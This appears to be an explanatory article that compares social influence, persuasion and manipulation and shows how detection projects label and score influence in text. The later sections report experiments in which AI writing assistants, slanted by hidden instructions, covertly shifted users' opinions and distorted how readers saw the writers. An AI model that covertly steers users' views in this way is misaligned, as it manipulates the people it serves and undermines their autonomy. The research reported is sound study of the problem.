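# Social influence, persuasion and manipulation: how the categories differ and what they can do for detecting influence in text

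## The three categories and how text is labelled

Social influence is any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that other people cause, whether or not they mean to. Persuasion is a narrower kind, a deliberate attempt to change someone's mind through communication that leaves the person free to refuse. Manipulation, another kind, is harder to define. Most writers use the word for influence that is neither an open appeal to reasons nor an outright threat, and most find it objectionable, but they disagree about why. Psychologists and philosophers have argued over these categories for decades, and computer scientists now use them to build programs that detect influence in text. Their builders must decide which sentences belong in which category.

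Everyday cases make that decision difficult. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend who wants you to come to the pub. You cannot afford it, but the friend implies that only a bad friend would stay at home, so you go. The paper offers three readings. If the friend was skilful and did no harm, this would be persuasion. If guilt drove you to do something you did not want to do, it would be manipulation. If you felt that you had no choice, it might be coercion. The friend's words are the same in all three readings, but your experience of the exchange differs, and a program that sees only the messages has no direct access to that experience.

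### Three working definitions

*Unraveling SITT* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version of the distinction. Its Social Influence Technique Taxonomy (SITT) lists 58 specific techniques, such as flattery or an appeal to scarcity, on which the team tested language models. Citing the psychologist Robert Cialdini, the paper defines social influence as all the processes through which other people shape someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. It defines persuasion, which it calls "persuasiveness", as a strategic and "often transparent" use of communication to change what people think or do, citing Richard Perloff's textbook on the subject. It defines manipulation, citing the psychologist David Buss, as "a covert or deceptive form of influence that bypasses rational scrutiny or autonomy".

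Social influence is the widest of the three categories. Persuasion and manipulation seem to differ in openness, but their definitions overlap. Persuasion is defined as only "often" transparent, so a hidden appeal could fit both. The definition of manipulation also allows influence to be covert without being deceptive, and requires only that it bypass a person's scrutiny or interfere with their autonomy.

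"Covert" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the target is unaware of being influenced at all, of how the influence works, or of the aim behind it. In the pub example, you know that your friend wants you to come, and you hear the remark about bad friends, but you may not realise that you are going out of guilt rather than because you expect a pleasant evening. Whether an annotator labels the influence covert therefore depends on which kind of unawareness they have in mind.

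Buss is a poor citation for this definition. The earlier of two relevant papers, *Tactics of Manipulation* (Buss, Gomes and colleagues, 1987), asks how people come to live in surroundings that suit them. People choose some surroundings, provoke some reactions without meaning to, and change their surroundings on purpose. The paper calls this last process manipulation. The term covers any tactic that someone intentionally uses to influence, change or exploit the environment, including other people, and "no insidious or malevolent intent need be implied".

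Their study shows how wide that sense is. They first asked 67 undergraduates what they do when they want a romantic partner to do something, or to stop doing something. From the answers they built a list of 35 acts. They then asked 118 undergraduates, who made up 59 dating couples, to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use each act, and to rate their partners in the same way. A factor analysis, which groups acts that tend to go together, produced six tactics:

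- charm, such as paying compliments
- silent treatment
- coercion, which includes demands, shouting and threats
- reason, which includes explaining why one wants something done
- regression, meaning pouting and sulking
- debasement, meaning that the person acts humble or lowers themselves

When people described how they got a partner to do something, reason averaged 5.31, against 3.13 for charm and 1.81 for coercion. So the most common tactic classed as manipulation was giving reasons, which most later writers would call the clearest case of persuasion.

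In the paper, covertness varies from one tactic to another. Partners agreed most about how often each of them used coercion, which Buss and colleagues suggest is because coercion is the most overt tactic. Partners agreed least about debasement, perhaps because it is more covert. Covertness can't be part of the definition, since the list includes an overt tactic.

The SITT paper cites the later study, Buss's *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992), whose abstract extends the list to twelve tactics. Reason is still among them, alongside additions such as monetary reward and "hardball", a mixture of threats, lies and violence. Nothing in the abstract limits manipulation to influence that is hidden or bypasses reason, so the covert sense in the SITT definition probably came from somewhere else. Muir and colleagues use a definition much closer to SITT's, taken from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum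 (2019), in which manipulation covertly targets weak points in a person's decision-making.

This citation slip can change how text is labelled. An annotator who followed Buss would mark a friend's honest explanation as manipulation, and one who followed the SITT wording would not. Two datasets could therefore use the label "manipulation" and cite Buss, yet contain quite different sentences.

### Two ways to arrange the categories

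Writers also disagree about how manipulation relates to persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely by Google DeepMind researchers, places coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion under influence. It counts as persuasion any attempt to shape a belief or action that the target could at least in theory resist, and divides it into two kinds. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Every act of manipulation is therefore also an act of persuasion, in what may be called the broad sense.

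El-Sayed and colleagues note that some authors use "persuasion" for all influence, including force and threats, while others use it only for rational persuasion. Their middle position has the practical advantage of allowing mixtures. They describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. The coach's speech as a whole is persuasion in the broad sense, and some of it is manipulation. If the two categories exclude each other, an annotator has to cut the speech into pieces, attach two labels or pick the part that seems to matter more.

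The other arrangement places the categories side by side. Muir and colleagues describe a continuum from persuasion through manipulation to coercion. Pressure on the target increases along it, from little or none at the persuasion end, where the target chooses freely, to the most at the coercion end, where the target has no real choice. They asked 164 people in the UK to place 40 influence techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). "Elicit feelings of guilt", the friend's technique, averaged 4.49, slightly to the coercive side of manipulation.

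That figure is only limited evidence about the pub example, because participants judged the technique in the abstract and were asked to imagine someone who wanted money, unpaid work or help with a crime. They might well have given a lower rating to a friend who wants company. An average near 4 can also result from a split between people who say "persuasion" and people who say "coercion". That seems unlikely for guilt, where the standard deviation was 1.10. "Make a request" had an average of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 2.23, so its average is a poor guide to what any one participant thought.

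Some accounts combine both arrangements. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a blog post on the ethics of online influence, treats social influence as a broad category that includes deception, coercion and manipulation, but also places manipulation in the grey area between persuasion and coercion. The accounts share a broad top category and differ on whether manipulation is a type of persuasion or a separate category beside it.

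Four neighbouring terms come up often enough to need a line each:

- **Coercion** is influence by force or threat that leaves the target no acceptable alternative.
- **Deception** is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation.
- **Propaganda** is organised communication to a mass audience, usually in the service of a political cause, that aims to steer opinion and often selects or distorts facts to do it.
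- **A nudge** is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as a new default option, that makes one outcome likelier without removing the others or making them much more costly.

Sentences that the friend might send show how this affects labels. The last column uses "manipulation" in Buss and colleagues' sense.

| Message | Nested | Side by side | Manipulation as any intentional influence |
|---|---|---|---|
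| "Sam is only in town tonight and hopes to see you." | Persuasion (rational) | Persuasion | Manipulation |
| "A real friend would come." | Persuasion and manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| "Come, or I'll tell your sister what you said about her." | Coercion | Coercion | Manipulation |

The first two columns differ only in how they label the guilt message, but a manipulation detector is meant to find guilt and similar appeals. Suppose that 100 such messages contain 60 that give honest reasons, 30 that play on guilt and 10 that threaten. Then 90 count as persuasion in a nested scheme and 60 in a side-by-side scheme. The labels in the first row are also right only if Sam really is in town. If Sam is in Spain and the friend knows it, the message is deception, and the same wording counts as manipulation in the nested scheme.

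### From annotation scheme to score

A detection project starts with an annotation scheme, which is the set of labels and the definitions, examples and instructions for using them. The designers must also specify the unit of text that receives a label. "A real friend would come" looks mild as a single message but worse in a conversation where the recipient has just explained that they have no money. The designers must also decide whether one text can have several labels, as a nested scheme requires.

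Several annotators then label the same texts separately, so that any agreement comes from the scheme and the texts, not from conversation. The researchers measure how well the annotators agree and settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by asking an expert. The resulting labels become the answer key. The researchers then either train a classifier on some of the labelled texts and test it on the rest, or give a language model the definitions and ask it to label the texts without further training. The model's score is how closely its labels match the key.

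Agreement between two annotators is usually reported as Cohen's kappa, because the plain percentage of matching labels can mislead. Two people who hardly ever say "manipulation" will match on most texts even if they never recognise the same case. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 messages as manipulation or not. Both say yes to 10 messages and both say no to 75. Ana alone says yes to another 10, and Ben alone to 5. They agree on 85 messages, so p_o is 0.85. Ana says yes to 20% of the messages and Ben to 15%. By chance they would both say yes 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time, and both say no 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time, so p_e is 0.71. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71)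 / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, so 0.48 is much less impressive than 85%. Kappa depends on the base rate, which is how common the category is. If Ana and Ben had each said yes to about half of the messages and still agreed on 85, chance agreement would be about 0.50 and kappa about 0.70. Related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two annotators.

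Suppose the answer key marks 20 of the 100 messages as manipulation, and the model flags 16 messages, 12 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are correct, here 12 out of 16, or 0.75. The other four are false accusations. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60, which means it misses eight. Plain accuracy, the share of all messages labelled correctly, is a poor guide when a category is rare, because a program that never flags anything would still be right about 80 of these 100 messages.

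The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1. A model that flags a single message, correctly, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.05. The ordinary average would be 0.53, but F1 is about 0.10. Real scores can also be uneven. In tests by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues on broad categories of influence in Polish, the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 0.647 and a recall of 0.340, which gives an F1 of 0.446. When a scheme has many labels, researchers may pool all the decisions before calculating F1 (a micro-average, as in that study) or calculate F1 for each label and take the mean (a macro-average).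 The macro-average gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the answer key is correct. In the earlier example of 100 messages, with 60 honest reasons, 30 appeals to guilt and 10 threats, a model that applies the side-by-side definitions perfectly labels 60 as persuasion. A nested key counts 90 as persuasion, so against that key the model's precision is 1.00, its recall 0.67 and its F1 0.80. Its F1 falls short of 1.00 only because the key defines persuasion more broadly.

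## From social influence to persuasion

How broadly an answer key should define persuasion depends on what distinguishes persuasion from other social influence. Social psychologists have mostly studied social influence by asking why people yield to one another. Their best-known theories cover many cases in which nobody is trying to change anyone's mind.

### Influence without a persuader

Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looks back on his 1950s model of three processes of influence. In compliance, a person goes along with someone to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they go along to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. In internalisation, they accept the new belief or behaviour because it fits values they already hold. If a friend gets you to go to the pub, you may go because the friend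 would otherwise sulk (compliance), because you see yourself as their loyal friend (identification), or because you believe people should make time for each other (internalisation).

The processes differ in when the changed behaviour appears. Compliant behaviour appears only when the influencer can observe it. Behaviour based on identification needs no observer, but it appears only when the person is thinking of the relationship. Internalised behaviour appears whenever the relevant values bear on the situation, unless other values outweigh them.

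Kelman tested this by playing Black first-year college students recorded interviews about the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Some heard a speaker with power over things they needed, some an attractive speaker, some a credible one, and a control group heard a speaker with none of these advantages. All then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would supposedly see, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one that did neither. As predicted, the powerful speaker's influence depended on students believing the speaker would see their answers, the attractive speaker's on the reminder, and the credible speaker's on neither. The same written answer could therefore come from any of the three processes, and a reader could tell which only from the conditions under which the student wrote it.

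The experiment used a persuasive message, but Kelman applies the model to any exchange in which one person influences another "deliberately or otherwise". For example, a trainee who picks up the manner of an admired surgeon is identifying with her, even if the surgeon never notices.

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) provides a second pair of categories. Informational influence means accepting what one learns from others as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to others' expectations, which people feel good about meeting and bad about failing to meet. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone may say what a group wants to hear without believing it, or believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

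Deutsch and Gerard adapted a task by Solomon Asch in which people say which of three lines matches a fourth. The right answer is easy to see, but the other participants work for the experimenter and sometimes all give the same wrong one. In the new version this happened on 24 of 36 judgements. Students who sat with the others and answered aloud followed the wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Other students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed what three fellow students had chosen but that the experimenters controlled. They still followed the wrong answer 5.92 times on average. When the experimenters told another set of anonymous students that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. Seven of these 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, compared with none in the anonymous condition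 without a prize.

As far as these students knew, nobody wanted to change their answers. The others were only reporting which line they saw. The lights carried a signal, but influence can also occur without one. BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of travellers who follow a crowd because they expect it to lead to the baggage carousel, although nobody in the crowd has told them anything.

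Robert Cialdini's six principles look more like a persuader's toolkit, and many detection projects use them that way:

- reciprocity: people feel that they should return a favour
- commitment and consistency: people who have agreed to one thing tend to agree to further requests in line with it
- scarcity: people want things more, and decide faster, when supplies are limited
- liking: people say yes more readily to those they like or resemble
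- authority: people trust experts and officials over their own judgement
- social proof: people do what many others are doing

Each describes a tendency in the person who is influenced, so it can operate even when nobody is exploiting it. A nearly empty shelf makes the last jar of coffee look attractive, whether the shop arranged it that way or ran low. You may feel indebted to a neighbour who clears the snow from your path, even if they want nothing in return.

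The principles also differ in how easily a text can use them. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) had twelve language models write arguments on subjects such as the death penalty and abortion, and four judges looked for the principles in 517 of the texts. At least three of the four judges found social proof in 59% of these texts and authority in 45.6%, but scarcity in only 8.3% and reciprocity in 1.9%. Scarcity and reciprocity are unsurprisingly rare, since an essay on the death penalty offers nothing in limited supply and has done the reader no favour to return.

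### What persuasion adds

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe describes persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, when that person has some measure of freedom. Worthington explains in *What is Persuasion?* that O'Keefe is listing the features shared by paradigm cases, the examples nearly everyone would accept, rather than giving a strict definition. For instance, ketchup is a paradigm case of a condiment, a burger bun is clearly not a condiment, and hummus is debatable. An example that lacks one of the five features of persuasion may therefore be a borderline case rather than clearly not persuasion. Removing the features one at a time shows what each contributes.

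Persuasion implies success, so "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense, while "I tried to persuade her, but I failed" does. Influence can occur even when an attempt backfires. Muir and colleagues describe people who react against pressure by doing the opposite of what the speaker wants. For example, a poster meant to put a teenager off vaping may instead make her curious about it, which is influence but not persuasion.

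Worthington points out that the verb "persuade" implies intention, so a speaker who changed Casey's mind by chance would have to say "I accidentally persuaded Casey". Suppose a commuter overhears a stranger complaining on the phone about delays and decides to drive instead. The stranger's words changed the commuter's mind, even though they weren't addressed to the commuter.

Persuasion requires **communication**. Worthington contrasts talking a roommate into going downstairs to clean the kitchen with pushing them down the stairs. Many nudges also work without communication. If a flatmate moves the biscuits to the top shelf so that you eat fewer of them, and you do, they have influenced you on purpose but communicated nothing.

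**A change in mental state.** When an officer shouts "Attention!", a trained soldier stands upright out of habit, before thinking about it. The order is intentional, successful communication, but it isn't persuasion because it doesn't change the soldier's opinions.

This feature is hard to apply because it is unclear how much of the mind has to change. For his doctoral research, Kelman had seventh-grade students hear a talk about comic books that went against their own views and then write essays. Students who were under strong pressure and offered an attractive reward conformed most in their essays, but separate questionnaires showed that attitudes changed most among students who had more freedom to write what they liked. The pressured students had at least formed an intention to write something agreeable. An intention is a mental state, so they would count as persuaded if any mental change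 were enough. Miller and Levine's *Persuasion* is stricter and requires private acceptance. By that standard, a student who only wrote what the experimenter wanted was influenced but not persuaded.

Persuasion requires **freedom**. A robber who says "Your money or your life" meets every other condition, since he intends the result, uses words, changes what the victim means to do and gets the wallet. But this is not persuasion, because the victim has no acceptable alternative. Freedom comes in degrees, however, and Worthington considers it a borderline case when a tenant lends a textbook after a roommate threatens eviction.

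Other definitions keep some of these features and drop others. Richard Perloff's encyclopedia entry *Persuasion, Message-Based* defines persuasion as an attempt to win others over to a new attitude or behaviour. The attempt must use symbols, such as words, take the form of a message and leave the audience free to choose. Robert Gass and John Seiter define persuasion as the activity of "creating, reinforcing, modifying, or extinguishing" beliefs, attitudes, intentions, motivations or behaviours within a communication context. LibreTexts' *Persuasion Defined* quotes this as an example of a far-ranging definition.

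| | O'Keefe | Perloff | Gass and Seiter | Miller and Levine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must it succeed? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Must it be intentional? | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Means | Communication | A transmitted message | A communication context | A communicative act |
| What changes | A mental state | Attitudes or behaviour | Beliefs, attitudes, intentions, motivations or behaviour | Private acceptance |
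| Freedom | Some measure | Free choice | Not stated | No force |
| Must it be open? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Because Gass and Seiter's definition includes "reinforcing", it covers a party leader's speech to loyal members, even if the speech changes no minds and only makes the members surer of what they already think. Rüdiger and Dayter (2025), in *Persuasion and Influence in Linguistic Research*, show that linguists disagree about such cases. An older definition, by Schmidt and Kess, requires a voluntary change in attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, while a later one, by Virtanen and Halmari, includes language that strengthens beliefs the audience already holds. Two annotators, each using one of these definitions, would label most of a campaign rally differently.

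Gass and Seiter's wording also allows for a single person who persuades themselves. The title of *Embracing Divergence* (Gass and Seiter, 2004) distinguishes pure from borderline cases of persuasion, and the abstract mentions similar disputes over whether "communication" has to be intentional, use symbols or involve two people.

### Does persuasion have to be open?

None of the four definitions mentions openness. People usually imagine persuasion as an open attempt, such as a lawyer addressing a jury or a child asking for a dog, but openness can be typical of persuasion without being required. If a shop assistant recommends a laptop for its battery life without mentioning the commission, and the customer is free to walk away, most people would still say that the assistant persuaded the customer, even though the assistant concealed a motive.

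Linguists go further and treat some kinds of concealment as ordinary tools of persuasion. Rüdiger and Dayter discuss implicit content, which a speaker conveys without stating it. The question "When did you stop trusting the mayor?" presupposes that you once trusted the mayor and no longer do. Listeners are less likely to question such content than an outright claim, so researchers on persuasive language pay attention to it.

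The best argument for requiring openness is that persuasion should leave people free to choose. CommGAP's *Persuasion*, a briefing for practitioners, describes people as making informed decisions about whether to comply with a message. If a free choice has to be informed, concealment can take away that freedom, to a degree that depends on what the speaker conceals. People who have no idea that anyone is influencing them don't get the chance to refuse. Someone who doesn't know why an advertisement appeals to them can still decide against the product. Someone who doesn't know the speaker's aim can still judge whether the battery lasts ten hours, though they might have checked more carefully had they known about the commission. At most, then, freedom requires people to know that someone is presenting them with a message. Full openness about methods and motives is typical of persuasion but not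 part of its definition, and covertness matters more as a proposed mark of manipulation.

### An attempt in the text, an effect in the reader

O'Keefe's first feature causes the most trouble for detection, because persuasion is an effect on the reader and the text does not contain that effect. The message "Sam is only in town tonight and hopes to see you" has the same words whether you go out or stay at home. A program that reads only the message can find at most an attempt to persuade. Its builders have to either use "persuasion" to mean the attempt, as Perloff does, or get information about the reader from another source.

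The Reddit forum Change My View supplies such information. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" symbol to any reply that changes their mind. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 3,456 of these posts and tested it on 807. Each post came with one reply that had earned a delta and a similar one that had not, so guessing would be right half the time.

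A simple model based on word counts reached 56.5%. Three language models, asked directly which reply was more persuasive, scored between 56.9% and 64.9%. A two-step method did much better, with its best version reaching 82.7%. Language models first rated each reply on eight qualities, such as how interesting, truthful or shareable it was. A classifier then used those ratings together with a prediction of belief change, drawn from separate experiments in which people had reported their beliefs before and after reading messages.

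The wording of a reply is therefore evidence of whether it will persuade. But the labels came from the deltas, and the researchers had paired every successful reply with a failed one, so they didn't test whether the classifier could pick out successes among ordinary replies. The language models also rated both replies in a pair together. A program on a live forum would have no such pairs, and most replies probably change nobody's mind. Change My View users are also unusual because they have asked to hear the other side. Deltas are an imperfect record as well, since people can change their minds without acknowledging it, as Hoang and colleagues note.

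Human judgement is not an easy substitute for measuring whether a message persuades people. Muir and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the perceived effectiveness of messages correlated with their actual effectiveness at 0.42, which means that perceived effectiveness accounts for only about 18% of the variation in actual effectiveness. An annotator who marks a paragraph "persuasive" is therefore recording an impression of it, not whether it persuaded anyone.

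### Arguments, cues and reasons

The reader also matters because people can agree with the same message for different reasons. The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, is the standard account of this. When people have the motivation and ability to elaborate, meaning to think about the content of a message, they take the central route and weigh the arguments. When they lack either, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as how likeable the speaker is, how expert they seem or how many arguments there are. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and a person may do some of both. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by careful thought will last longer and better resist later attacks.

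A leaflet about a blood-pressure drug might contain a paragraph of trial results and a photograph of a smiling cardiologist who recommends it. A patient who has to decide tomorrow may read the results closely. Someone leafing through it in a waiting room may notice only the cardiologist and come away with a good impression of the drug. If the trial results are weak, the patient will probably be unimpressed, but the person in the waiting room may not notice.

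University of Minnesota Libraries' *Persuasion* compares the two routes to similar distinctions by Shelly Chaiken, between systematic and heuristic thinking, and Daniel Kahneman, between slow and fast thinking. Kelman says that his three processes do not match up clearly with the two-route models. This is reasonable, since he asks what people gain by accepting influence, while those models are about how hard people think.

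A peripheral cue can be a good reason to believe something, so the two routes do not separate rational persuasion from less respectable influence. A cardiologist's recommendation of a heart drug is evidence that the drug works, though the cardiologist's smile is not. A patient who cannot interpret trial statistics may do well to rely on the recommendation. Liking is sometimes relevant too. If you and a friend usually enjoy the same films, your similarity gives you a reason to trust the friend's recommendation. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenged the split into two routes on related grounds, arguing that cues and arguments can both serve as evidence from which a person draws a conclusion.

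Careful thought doesn't prevent readers from being misled either. A reader may study a misleading graph for ten minutes and come away convinced of something false. The reader reached that belief by the central route, and if the graph's designer intended this, the designer deceived the reader.

Persuasion by cues is therefore rational persuasion when the cue bears on the claim and the hearer can assess it, as with a named expert whose qualifications anyone can look up. When the cue has no bearing on the claim, as with the smile, the influence still meets all four definitions of persuasion above, but it is not rational persuasion. This category is large and mostly harmless, and includes catchy tunes and pleasant voices. El-Sayed and colleagues would count the use of mental shortcuts as manipulation only where it is likely to damage a person's decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's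 *The Ethics of Manipulation* leads with the general question of whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is manipulation.

The model is of limited use for labelling the leaflet. An annotator can mark the trial results as an argument and the photograph as a cue, but which of them persuaded a particular reader depends on how much thought that reader gave the leaflet. Hoang and colleagues similarly argue that two-route models describe persuasion well but help little in predicting whether a given message will succeed.

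### The co-writing experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested these categories on a newer kind of influence, writing suggestions from GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. In the experiment, 1,506 people in the United States were asked to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, and they could accept its words one at a time by pressing a key.

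The program slanted the assistant by secretly adding an instruction. For one group, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other, why it is bad. Once a writer had expressed an opinion, GPT-3 tended to follow it, so the program repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters who checked the suggestions judged that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side.

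A separate group of 500 people labelled the opinions in the finished posts sentence by sentence, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Compared with people who wrote unaided, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Some of that was convenience. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's side, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. People also wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so most did not let it write for them.

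In a survey after the writing, 35% of people who had written unaided said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small and came from one session of a few minutes. Because the control group had no assistant, comparison with it cannot separate the effect of the slant from the effect of using an assistant, but the opposite shifts in the two assisted groups suggest that the slant was responsible.

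Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% called its suggestions unbalanced when it agreed with their view, and 30% did when it disagreed. About a third of those it agreed with thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those it disagreed with. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" but like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

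Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", and point out that a model may favour an opinion by accident, without any designer wanting to spread it. An accidental slant fits O'Keefe's description except for intention, since the writer's mental state changes through language and the writer is free to ignore every suggestion. By most of the definitions above, it would therefore be social influence and not persuasion. In the experiment, however, the researchers gave the assistant its slant on purpose, so the results directly demonstrate only influence that the researchers intended and concealed. An accidental slant of the same strength would probably have the same effect, since the writer would see the same suggestions, but accidental slants may well be weaker.

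The paper considers three explanations, the first two from Deutsch and Gerard. The suggestions may have supplied arguments that the writers hadn't thought of, which would be informational influence. Writers may have wanted to go along with a seemingly knowledgeable assistant, which would be normative influence, although their comments showed little sense of obligation. Or writing the sentences may have changed their views, because people partly infer what they think from what they say. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that information explains everything, because the slant appeared from the first sentence rather than building up as it would if arguments were gradually persuading people. This is weak evidence, because the assistant was already suggesting words in the first sentence, so the text could be slanted from the start even if the writer's opinion changed later, or changed because of the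 arguments.

Later work has strengthened the finding. According to AIhub, the team saw a similar shift when they repeated the experiment on another topic. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman, Jakesch and others published two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on issues including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people without it. The shift also appeared among those who accepted none of its suggestions, which is hard to explain if people simply come to believe what they have written. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

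In the new experiments, the AI writing assistant shifted attitudes more than similar suggestions did when people read them as static text, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. If the information in the arguments alone caused the shift, the two should have had about the same effect. Meeting an argument while writing one's own sentence seems to make it more persuasive.

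Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that the team had expected both to protect people, as they can with misinformation. This complicates the link between openness and freedom, because a warned writer knows that the assistant is slanted and can ignore it, but is influenced anyway. Science News reports that Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks AI for help, as a precaution. This may help, since Deutsch and Gerard's students followed the group much less often when they had first written down their own answers.

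AI writing assistants can also influence people who never interact with them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about political issues with and without AI, then showed the paragraphs to 11,091 readers who did not know which were AI-assisted. Writers seemed more opinionated and more competent when they used AI. In a further test with 8,798 readers, AI-assisted text was more persuasive when the AI had distorted the impression of the writer more. Readers were responding partly to a strength of opinion that the writer did not have and may not have meant to convey. The writers objected to many of the distortions when they learned of them, but still preferred the AI-assisted versions.

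## Manipulation as hidden influence or as bypassing reason

Detection researchers usually define manipulation as influence that is hidden, that bypasses reason, or both. The SITT taxonomy combines the two ideas in one phrase, while Muir and colleagues use a definition that centers on hidden influence. The ideas overlap, because nobody can reason about an influence they haven't noticed. But people also give in to influences they notice, and "bypassing reason" can mean several things.

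The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists everyday tactics that are useful for testing definitions of manipulation. In its example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another, and he has run out of reasons to give her. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, play on her fears or make her doubt her own judgement. Not everyone would call all of these manipulation, but a definition that excludes most of them probably describes something other than manipulation.

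### Influence without any deliberation

Rational persuasion works through a person's ability to weigh reasons. If manipulation is its opposite, it should bypass that ability. The standard example is a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that people see too briefly to notice but that makes them buy a Coke. Real subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning almost certainly don't work this well, but most people would call them manipulation if they did.

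Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, retells a less exotic case from the philosopher Eric Cave. Someone has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre with you. Halfway there, they trigger your compulsion to check the stove, so you turn back and you both miss the play, as they intended. You acted on a motive you weren't conscious of, against a plan you had thought about.

Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works like this, and the account would be far too strict as a general definition. It excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya can think about her guilt or about how unpleasant Irving will be if he sulks. Gorin gives the example of a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at his rallies to win over religious conservatives. He seems to manipulate the voters he wins over this way, yet his plan depends on their reasoning, since they have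 to infer from the quotations that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

Written influence is nearly always closer to the politician's speech than to the subliminal message, because readers usually have to understand a sentence before it can affect them, so a detector built on the strict definition would flag almost nothing.

### Influence without awareness

On a more promising version, manipulation bypasses conscious reasoning. The target may think hard about a decision while unaware of something that is shaping it. The political theorist Alan Ware (1981) suggested that targets of manipulation don't know or don't understand how someone is influencing them. Alan Strudler (2005) counts it as manipulation whenever someone changes your behaviour through a chain of events that works only because you are unaware of it.

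Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the most influential account of this kind in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulating people as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

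Their main argument is that hidden influence differs from both rational persuasion and coercion. People who argue with you or threaten you usually do so openly, so you can take their efforts into account. If you know that a friend wants company at a restaurant, you can discount her praise of the food, but you can't discount an influence you don't know about. People who find out about it later feel as if someone else made their decision.

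Lying is one way to hide an influence. If you get your partner to clean the house by falsely saying that your mother is about to visit, they make a sensible decision based on a false belief. But hidden influence can also be truthful. In another of Gorin's cases, a 90-year-old woman insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks would be wasted on her. He has already decided not to provide it, but he would like her to turn it down herself. Instead of saying that 90% of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10% do not, and she decides it is too risky without realizing that his wording made the difference.

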